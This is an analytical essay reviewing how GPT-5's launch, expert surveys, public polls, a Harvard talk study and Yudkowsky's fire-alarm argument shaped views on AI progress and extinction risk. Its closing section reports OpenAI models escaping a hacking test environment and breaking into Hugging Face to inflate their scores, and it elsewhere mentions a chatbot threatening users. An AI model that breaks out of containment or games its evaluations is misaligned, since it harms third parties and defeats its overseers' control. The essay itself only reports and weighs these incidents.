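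The political scientist David Karpf argued in *GPT5 and the end of naive AI futurism* that many technologies improve slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, and that during the quick phase the graph looks as if it will keep rising steeply forever. He also insisted on judging GPT-5 by what its promoters had promised, since investors were paying for that promise. Apple's Vision Pro headset was similarly impressive compared with its competitors but disappointing given its publicity.

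Karpf's standard is useful for judging the promoters. If Altman promises an expert in every subject and delivers something less, people should trust his next promise less. But the gap between a product and its advertising depends as much on the advertising as on the product, so it is a poor measure of progress. To find out whether progress had slowed, people had to compare GPT-5 with earlier models.

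### Which comparison?

Lovely argued that the critics compared GPT-5 with rivals that were a few weeks or months old, but remembered how GPT-4 compared with much older technology. On a combined score from several leading benchmarks, GPT-4 gets 25 out of 100 and GPT-5 gets 69. On a hard test of real-world programming, a late-2023 version of GPT-4 solved 2.8% of the problems and GPT-5 solved 65%.

The New Scientist writer told Lovely that he had relied partly on a coding test called HumanEval. GPT-3 got nothing right on it, GPT-4 got 67% and GPT-5 got 93.4%. GPT-4 left only 33 points to gain, so the second gain was bound to look smaller than the first. But GPT-5 eliminated four fifths of GPT-4's errors, a larger share than the two thirds of GPT-3's errors that GPT-4 eliminated.

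The time horizons avoid this problem because they have no maximum. They grew 33-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 27-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5, which Lovely concedes might be a relative slowdown. But the second increase took five months less. The horizon doubled about every 6.7 months over the first period and every 6.1 months over the second, so on this measure progress did not slow down.

These numbers are stronger evidence against the claim that progress had stalled than against Marcus's argument. Lovely acknowledges research by METR suggesting that AI tools can slow programmers down while making them think they are faster, and that code that passes automatic tests often needs a lot more work. Rising scores on programming tests also cannot establish whether a model can handle problems unlike those in its training.

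Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI*, explains why the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5 felt small. Between GPT-3 and GPT-4, OpenAI released only one important intermediate model, so users got most of the gain at once. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5 it released several, including the reasoning models o1 and o3, while Anthropic and Google released strong models of their own, so regular users already had most of the improvement before GPT-5 came out in August 2025. Mowshowitz quotes a commentator who noted that OpenAI could have called o3 GPT-5 four months earlier, or given the name to a stronger model four months later. The reaction would presumably have been different each time, although the underlying research would have been the same.

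The stronger model already existed. In July 2025 it had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a result that a panel of superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and AI experts 8.6%. This very surprising success and the mildly disappointing product came within about a month of each other. The public could use only the product, and it had more influence in Washington, although the Olympiad result was stronger evidence.

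Mowshowitz and Marcus also disagreed about whether GPT-5 was a fair test of *scaling*, which means improving models by making them bigger. Marcus had written in the New York Times that GPT-5 showed the gains from scaling had slowed. Mowshowitz replied that OpenAI had designed GPT-5 to be cheap to run, and that it was obviously smaller than the company's previous model, GPT-4.5. Marcus had already told other critics on Twitter that OpenAI had implied the opposite, and that if a company built on scaling had stopped making its models bigger, that was itself a sign of diminishing returns. That is a good point, and Mowshowitz accepts part of it, agreeing that size alone had become a relatively expensive way to make progress. But companies were also improving models by other means, such as giving them more time to reason, so progress could continue even if scaling stopped working.

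### How much disappointment was justified?

People who had expected very fast progress did have reason to change their minds. Before 2025, Ryan Greenblatt had taken seriously the possibility that models would reach a time horizon of eight hours by about August 2025, but he reported in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) that they had not. The horizon had been doubling about every 135 days that year, faster than the historical rate of about every 210 days, but without very large jumps. At the 2025 rate, GPT-5 was about eight months short of eight hours. Someone who had expected the fastest scenario should therefore have moved their forecast back by roughly eight months, not concluded that AGI was decades off.

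Mowshowitz likewise thought that GPT-5 made AGI within the next six months or a year less likely. He also trusted Anthropic's forecasts less, because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had predicted in March 2025 that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months, and by September the share was closer to 40%. But he thought it absurd to claim that AGI within a decade had been disproved. Marcus himself, asked on Twitter, suggested 8 to 15 years. Mowshowitz considered that "crazy soon" and hardly a reason for a government to stop preparing.

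The people most worried about AI reacted in much the same way. For an article in MIT Technology Review, Lovely interviewed 20 people who study or campaign for AI safety. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* reports that most of them now expected dangerous systems slightly later than they had a year before, but they remained as committed to their cause. The researcher Jeffrey Ladish said, "Thank God we have more time." Stuart Russell said the case for concern "isn't about imminence".

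This follows from the two factors, though it could look like a refusal to learn from evidence. A delay makes advanced AI much less likely to arrive by 2030, but only slightly less likely to arrive by 2060. It doesn't make the machines safer when they come unless people use the extra time for that. Russell's position would be suspicious only if he had treated fast progress as proof that AI was dangerous and then refused to count slow progress as evidence against that.

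A product can also move the two factors in opposite directions. Said Kaymakci, a consultant who had believed that AGI was close, wrote in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5 Rollout Disaster Ruined My Faith in AGI* (2025) that the launch revealed a plateau. But he added that if OpenAI really was approaching AGI, that now alarmed him more, because a company that couldn't manage a product launch might be just as clumsy with something it couldn't withdraw. If a person's chance of advanced AI by 2040 fell from 20% to 10% after reading the reviews, and the chance of catastrophe if it arrived rose from 10% to 20%, the overall risk would still be 2%. One bad launch is weak evidence for either change, but Kaymakci was right to consider them separately.

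### What happened next

Later models showed that progress had not stalled, which settled the narrower dispute. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with actual progress over the 18 months up to October 2026, which included the GPT-5 launch. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most. AI experts came closer but still expected slower progress than occurred, as did Todd, whom many people had accused of believing company hype. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they promised in six months took six to 18 months.

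The record is less clear on Marcus's deeper claim. He had noted that GPT-5 trailed a competitor on the ARC-AGI-2 test. By September 2026, according to ARC Prize, GPT-6 Astra was more efficient than the median human tester on most levels of the next version, ARC-AGI-3. If that skill carries over to unfamiliar problems outside games, it is evidence against a permanent inability to handle them. But Marcus had predicted that *pure* scaling would fail, and Todd credits the progress to larger training runs, learning from rewards, more time to reason, and the software that turns models into agents. Marcus may have been right that size alone was not enough, but wrong to expect this to hold the field back for long.

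The sceptics of August 2025 had reason to be disappointed, but they were unlucky in their choice of evidence. Believers who rely on an impressive demonstration could be misled in the same way. A review in The Argument of predictions about AI in 2025 found that those based on "vibes" had done badly, whether the writers hated AI or simply liked technology.

Professional forecasters now try to use better evidence than product launches or general impressions. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, estimates when a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI. The project's original model used METR's time horizons, but nobody knows what horizon corresponds to that point. Its forecasters now prefer to start from how much AI speeds up the companies' own engineers. If AI makes engineers work 1.5 times as fast, the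 gain is 0.5, and the forecasters estimate how long that gain takes to double and extend the trend. In August 2026, this new evidence made their timelines slightly shorter and the forecasters somewhat more confident in them. The method depends on knowing how much AI speeds up engineers inside a few companies, which the public can't learn by trying the latest chatbot.

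## Did new products make researchers and the public more worried?

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks, and all three understood the technology behind ChatGPT long before the public had heard of it. In the spring of 2023, Hinton and Bengio began to warn that people might lose control of AI, while LeCun, who had seen the same systems, continued to dismiss such fears. Since the three disagreed about what the new chatbots meant, the products alone can't have settled the question.

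### What Hinton and Bengio changed their minds about

Hinton left Google in May 2023 so he could speak freely about the risks. He told the New York Times that he had expected machines to become smarter than people in 30 to 50 years or later, but no longer did. On Twitter he guessed 5 to 20 years, "without much confidence".

Hinton gave his reasons to MIT Technology Review. For decades he had thought of artificial neural networks as poor imitations of the brain, which would improve as they came to resemble it. Now he suspected that they learned in a better way. He estimated that GPT-4 had at most a trillion connections, against about 100 trillion in a human brain, yet held hundreds of times more knowledge than any one person. This comparison is shaky, since GPT-4 needed far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Hinton's other reason was that identical copies of a digital network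 can each learn something different and share it almost at once, while people have to teach one another slowly. This had always been true of neural networks, but the new models made him take it seriously.

Hinton told Wired that his alarm began when PaLM, a language model from Google, explained why a joke was funny, so ChatGPT wasn't the first system to alarm him either.

Bengio had known the arguments about loss of control for years but had thought they concerned the distant future. In July 2023 he told a US Senate subcommittee that he and many other leading researchers used to think human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but now believed it could take anything from a few years to a few decades. The short end of that range worried him most because it left so little time to prepare.

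Both men had therefore changed their minds mainly about when advanced AI might arrive. Neither thought that the chatbots of 2023 could take over. They are also famous partly because they changed their minds, so we can't tell from their cases how typical they were.

### Researchers brought their dates forward but not their estimates of the risk

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, happened to survey researchers before and after ChatGPT's launch. Its respondents had recently published at leading AI conferences.

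| | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|
| When researchers answered | June to August 2022 | October 2023 |
| Number of respondents | 738 | 2,778 |
| Even odds that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2060 | 2047 |
| Even odds that machines can fully take over every occupation | 2164 | 2116 |
| Median chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment | 5% | 5% |

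The first date moved forward by 13 years in little more than one year. It had moved by only one year between AI Impacts' 2016 and 2022 surveys. The language models of 2022 and 2023 very probably contributed to the larger shift.

The dates themselves are not very reliable. Machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people could presumably take over every occupation, yet the 2023 respondents put the two milestones 69 years apart. That gap is five times as large as the change between surveys. The direction of the change is more reliable, because both dates moved the same way.

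Researchers' median estimate of the risk did not change. When AI Impacts asked them to divide 100% among five possible outcomes of advanced AI, the average share for "extremely bad" fell from 14% in the first survey to 9% in the second. Part of that fall may come from asking different people, since the first survey covered two publication venues and the second covered six. Medians can also hide small changes because people often give round numbers such as 5%. Still, there is no sign in these surveys that ChatGPT made the typical researcher think AI was more dangerous, though they do suggest it made researchers expect advanced AI sooner.

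Researchers' views may have changed a good deal since then, but Kestin and Soares (2026) still used the 2023 survey as their benchmark for expert opinion in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. They report that 1,321 researchers answered the question about extinction, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. A minority with very high estimates pulls the mean up, so articles that quote the mean can give a very different impression of the same answers from articles that quote the median.

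More recently, the AI Futures Project revised its forecasts without waiting for a product launch. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, all the forecasters expected AI that could replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed development. Previously, even the forecaster with the earliest estimate had given only a 50% chance of its arriving before 2029. Their main evidence was an estimate of how much AI was already speeding up research inside one company.

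### What Mythos changed for Amodei

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, uses Claude Mythos Preview as important evidence in his case for stricter laws. His June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, calls the model the most emblematic sign of how powerful and risky AI had become in the preceding months. The model showed that leading AI systems could seriously threaten computer security, with possible consequences for banks, infrastructure and national security.

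Until then, Anthropic had mostly supported transparency laws, which make developers publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents. Amodei says he already expected AI to become dangerous. But in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the danger would take, so a detailed law might have created pointless paperwork while missing the real risks. It was also hard to persuade policymakers who saw only what AI could do at the time and thought it looked like another consumer app.

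Amodei now wants an independent body to test the most powerful models before release, much as regulators test aircraft. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model that failed. He thinks stricter rules may become necessary, perhaps soon, but he doesn't want to propose them until there is evidence for them.

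Mythos changed what Amodei thought he could ask of governments and gave him a clearer idea of what the rules should cover, but it does not seem to have changed his mind about whether AI is dangerous. It is strong evidence about hacking, a form of misuse, and weaker evidence about machines with goals of their own. Amodei is more tentative about the latter, writing that serious risks of that kind "may not be far behind". He also runs the company that built the model, so he has an interest in how powerful the model appears and in which rules his competitors must follow.

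### Public concern jumped once

It is difficult to measure how the public's views have changed because, as Our World in Data points out, most surveys of attitudes to AI capture only a single moment. One of the best exceptions comes from the Pew Research Center, which has asked Americans the same question every year since 2021. It asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, published the latest results, from a survey of 3,488 adults in June 2026. These are the percentages who were more concerned than excited:

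| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 37 | 38 | 52 | 51 | 50 | 52 |
| Ages 18–29 | 31 | 29 | 42 | 39 | 47 | 55 |
| Ages 30–49 | 34 | 34 | 48 | 47 | 48 | 51 |
| Ages 50–64 | 41 | 43 | 59 | 56 | 52 | 47 |
| Ages 65 and over | 43 | 45 | 61 | 59 | 56 | 59 |

Concern rose by 14 points between Pew's 2022 and 2023 surveys and has hardly moved since. Pew ran the 2022 survey in mid-December, about two weeks after ChatGPT came out, and found almost the same level of concern as a year earlier. The jump must have come during the following months, as ChatGPT spread and warnings about AI multiplied.

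After that, companies released models that could reason, agents that could work for hours, and GPT-5, but concern among adults as a whole stayed between 50% and 52%. If striking products reliably made people more worried, concern should have kept rising, and it had plenty of room to do so.

Although overall concern has been stable since 2023, it has risen by 13 points among adults under 30 and fallen by 12 points among those aged 50 to 64. Fear for jobs may be part of the reason. The share of under-30s who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026. But that share also rose slightly among people aged 50 to 64, who became less concerned overall, so fear for jobs can't explain everything. Gallup (2026) asked a different question and found a similar change among adults under 30. The share who thought that AI did more harm than good rose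 from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026.

Pew Research Center (2026) found that chatbot use had grown substantially since summer 2024, with about a quarter of adults using chatbots every day, and that majorities still thought AI was advancing too quickly. So avoiding the technology was not what made people wary.

### Two other comparisons across the launch

The Sentience Institute, a research organisation that studies attitudes to possible digital minds, also polled Americans before and after ChatGPT's release. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) compares a survey of 1,232 adults in late 2021 with one of 1,169 different adults in April and May 2023. The researchers recruited both samples in the same way and showed everyone the same definitions.

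| "Robots/AIs may be harmful to…" | Agreed in 2021 | Agreed in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| "me personally" | 50.7% | 58.7% |
| "people in the USA" | 64.5% | 70.4% |
| "future generations of people" | 69.2% | 74.7% |

All three increases are too large to be plausibly due to sampling error, but they are much smaller than the gap between the first row and the last. A year before ChatGPT, more than two thirds of Americans already thought that AI might harm future generations. The biggest increase was in the share who thought that it might harm them personally, as one might expect when people start using at work and at home a technology they knew mainly from films.

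About one in five people in 2023 believed that some existing AI was sentient, meaning that it could feel happiness or suffering. This share had not changed significantly since 2021, so a chatbot used by millions of people apparently did not lead many more of them to believe that machines have feelings.

Elected officials' views shifted more than the public's. In *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 524 county, town and township officials in the spring of 2022 and 504 a year later. The share who expected the overall effects of AI up to 2100 to be negative rose from 35% to 55%, while the share who expected them to be positive fell from 37% to 22%. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74%, with the largest increase among Republicans, from 43% to 68%.

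The officials' views had changed, but more than half of them said in 2023 that they did not know enough to make decisions about AI.

### More talk, but no gloomier

If ChatGPT had frightened people directly, their online posts should have shown it. *Public Perception of Generative AI on Twitter* (Miyazaki, Murayama and colleagues, 2023) covers about three million English posts on AI tools, written between January 2019 and March 2023, and a separate sample of posts tagged as being about AI in general. The number of people writing about AI was steady until December 2022 and then rose sharply. Google searches followed the same pattern.

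The tone of the posts barely changed. A program rated each post as positive, neutral or negative, and the only sharp change after ChatGPT came from posts about cryptocurrency, whose promoters had started associating themselves with AI. Miyazaki and colleagues also followed individual users for 60 days before and after their first post about one of the new tools. After that post, they wrote about AI more often, but no more or less favourably. The main exception to the generally positive mood was among illustrators, who objected to companies training image generators on their work without permission.

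The launch of a more capable model did not make attitudes more negative in China either. In *Last Week with ChatGPT*, Tian, Tong and colleagues (2023) compared about 145,000 posts on ChatGPT from Weibo, China's largest microblogging site, written before and after the release of GPT-4 in March 2023. Most posts were neutral. On ChatGPT in education, critical posts outnumbered favourable ones, but attitudes became somewhat more positive after GPT-4's release.

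These results measure something different from the polls they seem to contradict. People who post about a new tool often enjoy it. Many of the Weibo posts were about homework, exams and cheating. Someone can also be delighted by a chatbot's poem while fearing what a later system will do. The Twitter data end four days after the date on the letter calling for a pause, so they miss most of the public argument over the dangers. They do show that awareness of AI can rise sharply while the mood stays the same.

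### Did ChatGPT cause the rise in concern?

The timing suggests that new products may have raised concern. Pew's results are especially suggestive because concern was flat from 2021 to 2022, so the jump did not continue an existing trend. The other two comparisons each have only one survey from before the launch, so they cannot show whether concern was already rising.

But in the same months, Microsoft's chatbot threatened users, Hinton resigned, and hundreds of experts signed a statement about extinction. Hatz and colleagues say they cannot rule out other influences on the officials. Some of these events happened partly because of ChatGPT, and newspapers would have paid less attention to the others without it. In that case ChatGPT did raise concern, but by drawing attention to the warnings rather than by frightening the people who tried it.

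The breakdown by age fits this indirect route better. Between 2022 and 2023, concern rose by 16 points among Americans aged 50 and over and by 13 points among those under 30, although young people were much more likely to have used ChatGPT. Older people must have got much of their impression from something other than using it, most likely the news.

People may also have come to understand the question differently. In 2021 "artificial intelligence" might have made them think of robots or film recommendations, and by 2023 many probably thought of ChatGPT. If their answers changed, they may have changed their opinion of AI or only their idea of what AI is. The Sentience Institute's definitions reduce this problem but can't remove it.

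None of these surveys isolated the effect of a product. To do that, researchers would have to give the product to some randomly chosen people, keep it from others, and compare their views.

### The polls of autumn 2026

In September 2026 AI was in the news for frightening reasons, including warnings from people inside AI companies and reports that OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test. Several pollsters asked Americans about AI within a few weeks.

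Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) reports a poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September. In it, 39% said that AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August and the highest figure since Reuters and the polling firm Ipsos began asking in March. Only 11% saw a positive impact. The headline overstates the rise, which chance alone could have produced, because the margin of error is three points for the poll and a little over four for the difference between two such polls. Most respondents (69%) said they had followed reports of AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight.

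Quinnipiac University also found little change over a longer period. In its poll *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 53% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, and 34% expected more good than harm. Those figures had hardly changed since March, when Quinnipiac had already noted that people were using AI more and liking it less.

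Concern about the pace of AI development was also widespread before September. In May, 71% of respondents to a YouGov (2026) poll said AI was moving too fast. When a later poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC asked a similar question, 64% chose "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow" (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). The two pollsters used different methods, so the lower figure in the later poll doesn't mean that people had become calmer. But the results do count against the idea that September's news made a contented public worried.

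In 2022, Democratic and Republican officials disagreed widely about regulation, but a year later they were closer together. The public has since become divided by party over how serious the risk itself is. In a poll of 18 to 21 September for the Economist, reported in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45% of Independents and 29% of Republicans.

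### Fear of extinction is a separate question

People can worry about jobs, privacy or cheating in schools without expecting AI to kill anyone, so Pew's question about daily life doesn't measure how many people fear extinction. Polls specifically about extinction have produced very different results.

In a 2023 survey of 1,099 people by Anthis and colleagues, 47.9% agreed that "AI is likely to cause human extinction" and 57.2% agreed that humanity would be able to control powerful AI systems. Those figures add up to more than 100%, so at least one person in twenty agreed with both. This suggests that some people agreed with whatever statement they were shown, or had no settled view.

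MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports a survey of 1,110 adults from the end of 2024, in which 36% were concerned that AI would end the human race. In a 2026 YouGov survey on technology in general, 41% were concerned that *some* technology would do so. Then, in September 2026, Quinnipiac reported that 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival.

| Survey | What people agreed with or were concerned about | Share |
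|---|---|---|
| Anthis and colleagues, 2023 | AI is likely to cause human extinction | 47.9% |
| MarketingProfs, late 2024 | AI will cause the end of the human race | 36% |
| YouGov, 2026 | A technology will cause the end of the human race | 41% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |

The last two figures about AI come from differently worded questions, so they don't show that fear doubled in less than two years. It takes much less worry to be concerned that future systems *could potentially threaten* survival than to be concerned that AI *will* end the human race. In *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it*, an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of an earlier YouGov poll, a commenter warned that even the usual "how concerned, if at all, are you" wording probably biases the answers. People also don't necessarily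 act on the fears they report to pollsters. Another commenter pointed out that more than half of young people in one survey thought climate change had doomed humanity, but that green parties had not seen a surge of support.

The most useful figures compare similar groups over time. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023 about AI causing the end of humanity. By September 2026, 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were concerned. Even the figure for liberals was 12 points below Quinnipiac's average for everyone, which shows how much the question's wording matters.

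Liberals and conservatives could use the same chatbots and read about the same incidents, so new products alone can't explain why only one group became more afraid. Politics is a likelier explanation. President Trump had opposed slowing AI down, and 67% of adults in the AP-NORC poll disapproved of how he was handling AI. Hatz and colleagues cite research showing that once an issue becomes partisan, people tend to take their views from their own side's politicians.

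Some evidence also links using AI with fear of extinction. In an earlier YouGov poll, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned that AI would end humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. Using the products may alarm people, but it could equally be that people interested in AI both use it more and read more about its dangers.

Even now, most Americans worry more about people using AI to do harm than about AI acting on its own. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most people worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people. But when Quinnipiac asked which concerned them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% chose autonomous agents doing so. The abilities of today's products are directly relevant to the danger that concerns the larger group more.

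### What an hour of argument did

None of these surveys separates the effects of products, news and politics. A study at Harvard in March 2026 examined the simpler question of whether people become more worried when they hear the case for danger and no new product is involved.

Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes at a public book event. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising objections such as that language models may be easier to align because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. Before and after the event, Kestin and Soares asked people to estimate the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, assuming that companies could proceed largely unimpeded.

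About 180 people attended, and 89 answered both times. Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people did not change their answer at all, but among those who did, 29 went up and six went down. The effect depended heavily on how much they had heard about the subject before:

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Went up | Went down | Average change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
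| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Kestin and Soares avoided some of the problems with the polls by asking the same people twice, about an hour apart, so neither a new product nor a change in the sample can explain the result. The pattern also makes sense, because the people who had heard least beforehand had the most to learn. But the apparent fall among experts comes from just two people.

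The study has serious weaknesses. Soares was both the speaker and one of the two researchers. People who choose to attend an evening talk about a book with that title are not typical, and their average estimate before the talk was far above the AI researchers' median of 5%. No comparison group heard a talk on something else or a case for optimism. Although the answers were anonymous, some people may have given a higher number the second time because they could tell what the speaker hoped for.

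Kestin and Soares also report a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1. It compares the hypothesis that people who changed their answers were more likely to go up than down with the hypothesis that both were equally likely. The ratio shows that the event moved opinion upward in that room, but it doesn't measure how strong the case for danger is, since a persuasive but mistaken talk could have had the same effect.

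The newcomers became more confident as well as more worried, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the whole audience. Kestin and Soares took their second measurement before the audience went home, so it is not known whether that confidence lasted.

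## Why do some warnings spread when similar ones do not?

The people at Soares's talk had chosen to hear a warning about AI. Most people hear one only if it spreads, and most warnings don't. In February 2026 the head of a safety team left Anthropic and issued a public warning that drew about a million views in two days. Seven months later a little-known colleague left with a similar warning, which drew more than 100 million views.

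### Smoke in the waiting room

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) gives a well-known explanation of why people fail to act on warnings about AI. It starts from an experiment, published by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley in 1968, in which students completed a questionnaire in a room that began to fill with smoke. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10% of the time. In five of eight groups of three real students, nobody reported the smoke, even when it was thick enough to make them cough.

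If each student in a group of three had independently had the same 75% chance of acting as a student alone, all three would have stayed put in one group in 64 (25% × 25% × 25%). Latané and Darley saw this in five groups out of eight. Eight groups is a small sample, but luck can't plausibly explain a gap that large. Yudkowsky had also read several replications and found the effect "blatant", though he was a little cautious because other famous psychology results had recently failed to replicate.

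The usual explanation is that nobody wants to look panicky. Each student tries to look calm while glancing at the others, who are doing the same, so everyone concludes that there is no emergency. Yudkowsky thinks people leave when a fire alarm sounds because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody will look foolish. An alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke coming from under a door, and he couldn't remember ever leaving a building because of an alarm and finding a real fire.

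Yudkowsky argued that AI would give many signs of danger but never a clear alarm. After an impressive result, people can always say the task was easier than it looked, and sometimes they are right. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, researchers mostly learned that a machine could play chess without general intelligence. Yudkowsky thought the later victories at Go were more significant, but he admitted that neither he nor anyone else knew whether they meant AGI was ten years away.

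The public also cannot rely on experts to raise the alarm. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was 50 years off, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky chose these examples, and it would be easy to list technologies that experts wrongly thought were close. He accepts that people who say "fifty years" are sometimes right, but argues that an expert who doesn't yet see how to build something feels the same whether it is fifty years away or two.

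He once tested this on a panel of well-known AI researchers, most of whom agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive achievement that they were very confident nobody could manage within two years. After a silence, he got two tentative answers. One panellist was confident that no program would reach 80% on a test of common sense, where the best result was then 50% to 60%. A few months later a program reached about 70%, which did not disprove the forecast but removed half its safety margin.

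Yudkowsky also suggests a way for people to check their own reasons for waiting. Someone who sees an even chance of AGI within some number of years may feel that this is too uncertain to act on. They can ask whether they would still hesitate if everyone else on Earth gave the same odds and agreed on what to do about them. If they would not, uncertainty about when AGI will arrive was not the reason for their hesitation.

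### Did ChatGPT set off the alarm?

In the essay, Yudkowsky predicted that before AGI itself there would be "no unmistakable sign" that everyone agreed on and that let people act without worrying they were too early. He added that if there was any general panic, it would start with a Hollywood movie, rest on terrible reasoning and focus on fairly trivial dangers.

After ChatGPT came out, some people thought Yudkowsky had been wrong. Within six months the heads of three leading AI companies had signed a statement about human extinction, and no film was involved. He had expected heads of major research groups to go on dismissing fears about AI until almost the end. Some still do, but he did not foresee the most prominent ones signing.

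His main prediction has held up better. He listed the conditions that leading researchers had given for believing AGI was close, and one was an AI that seemed smart in conversation. He thought no system would meet that condition until it was AGI. One reader of the essay later commented that ChatGPT did seem pretty smart in conversation, and asked whether it was AGI or the impression was wrong. Researchers disagreed about the answer, so ChatGPT was an ambiguous sign of AGI rather than a clear one.

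Whether 2023 counts as an alarm depends on what an alarm is for. On Yudkowsky's account, an alarm doesn't have to prove anything and only has to make it socially safe to react. The extinction statement did that, since afterwards a researcher could say in public that AI might kill everyone without looking like a crank. But people also know what to do when they hear a fire alarm. Another reader of the essay pointed out that we leave the building partly because we have practised since childhood. Nobody had practised for AI, and the signatories hadn't agreed on what to do about the risk they called a priority.

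### Different audiences, different triggers

A *risk awareness moment*, a term coined in 2023, is a point after which concern about extreme risks from AI is high enough in a particular audience to make extreme measures possible, though not inevitable. An accident or a book could bring it about, and concern could build slowly or all at once. The audience that matters depends on the measure, so it may be a mistake to look for a single alarm for everyone. A safety agreement between companies requires their leaders to be worried, while a national law requires worried people in government and perhaps worried voters.

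This idea is more useful as vocabulary than as a theory. It explains why concern can be high without leading to action, since two governments may both see the danger and still not trust each other to slow down. But if nobody takes the extreme measures, it is hard to tell whether they were possible, so people can keep arguing about whether such a moment has occurred.

In *Current Attitudes Toward AI Provide Little Data Relevant to Attitudes Toward AGI*, Seth Herd applies Ruthenis's argument about alignment to public opinion. He argues that people have not yet seen the kind of AI that the warnings are about. The chatbots he had in mind had no lasting goals and did nothing until someone asked them a question, so it was hard to believe they could threaten anyone. An intelligent machine that pursued its own goals and persisted over time might cause a very different reaction, even if it was too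 incompetent to be dangerous.

Herd thinks the reaction could come suddenly, as it did with COVID, when a few very worried people forcefully told their friends and average attitudes changed within weeks. He expects many expert sceptics to change their minds too, because most of them simply don't believe that AGI is coming soon. He admits that the post is "somewhat dashed off". One weakness of the comparison is that people soon knew someone who had caught COVID, whereas few will ever meet the victim of an escaped AI agent. Still, Herd wrote before agents were common, so the events of 2026 are a fair test of his idea.

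### How a belief can spread by itself

Sometimes a warning spreads mainly because it is already spreading. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, describes this as an availability cascade, a term from the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein for the spread of a belief through repetition. A cascade can amplify a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of the audience does not indicate whether the warning is right.

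Lichtenberg also mentions *information cascades*, in which people copy one another for good reasons. Suppose there are two new restaurants, and each passer-by has a private hunch about which is better, with a 70% chance of being right. The first two people go into the one on the left. The third favours the one on the right, but two hunches outweigh one, so the sensible choice is to go left as well. The same is true for everyone who follows, whatever their own hunch.

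An hour later the restaurant on the left is full, but the crowd still reflects only two people's hunches. The chance that it is the better restaurant is about 84%, the same as when only two people were inside. The first two hunches are both wrong on about one evening in eleven, and then everybody eats at the worse restaurant. A cascade like this is also easy to break. If a cook who has worked in both kitchens and judges correctly 95% of the time walks past the full restaurant into the empty one, other people should follow.

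### July to September 2026

On 16 July, Hugging Face reported an unusually automated cyberattack. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that its own models were responsible. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) recounts that the models were taking a test of hacking ability when they got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for material that would raise their scores. The immediate harm was limited, but many people called the incident a warning shot. Marius Hobbhahn, whose organisation tests AI models for deception, asked what people should expect from far more powerful models if OpenAI could not contain these.

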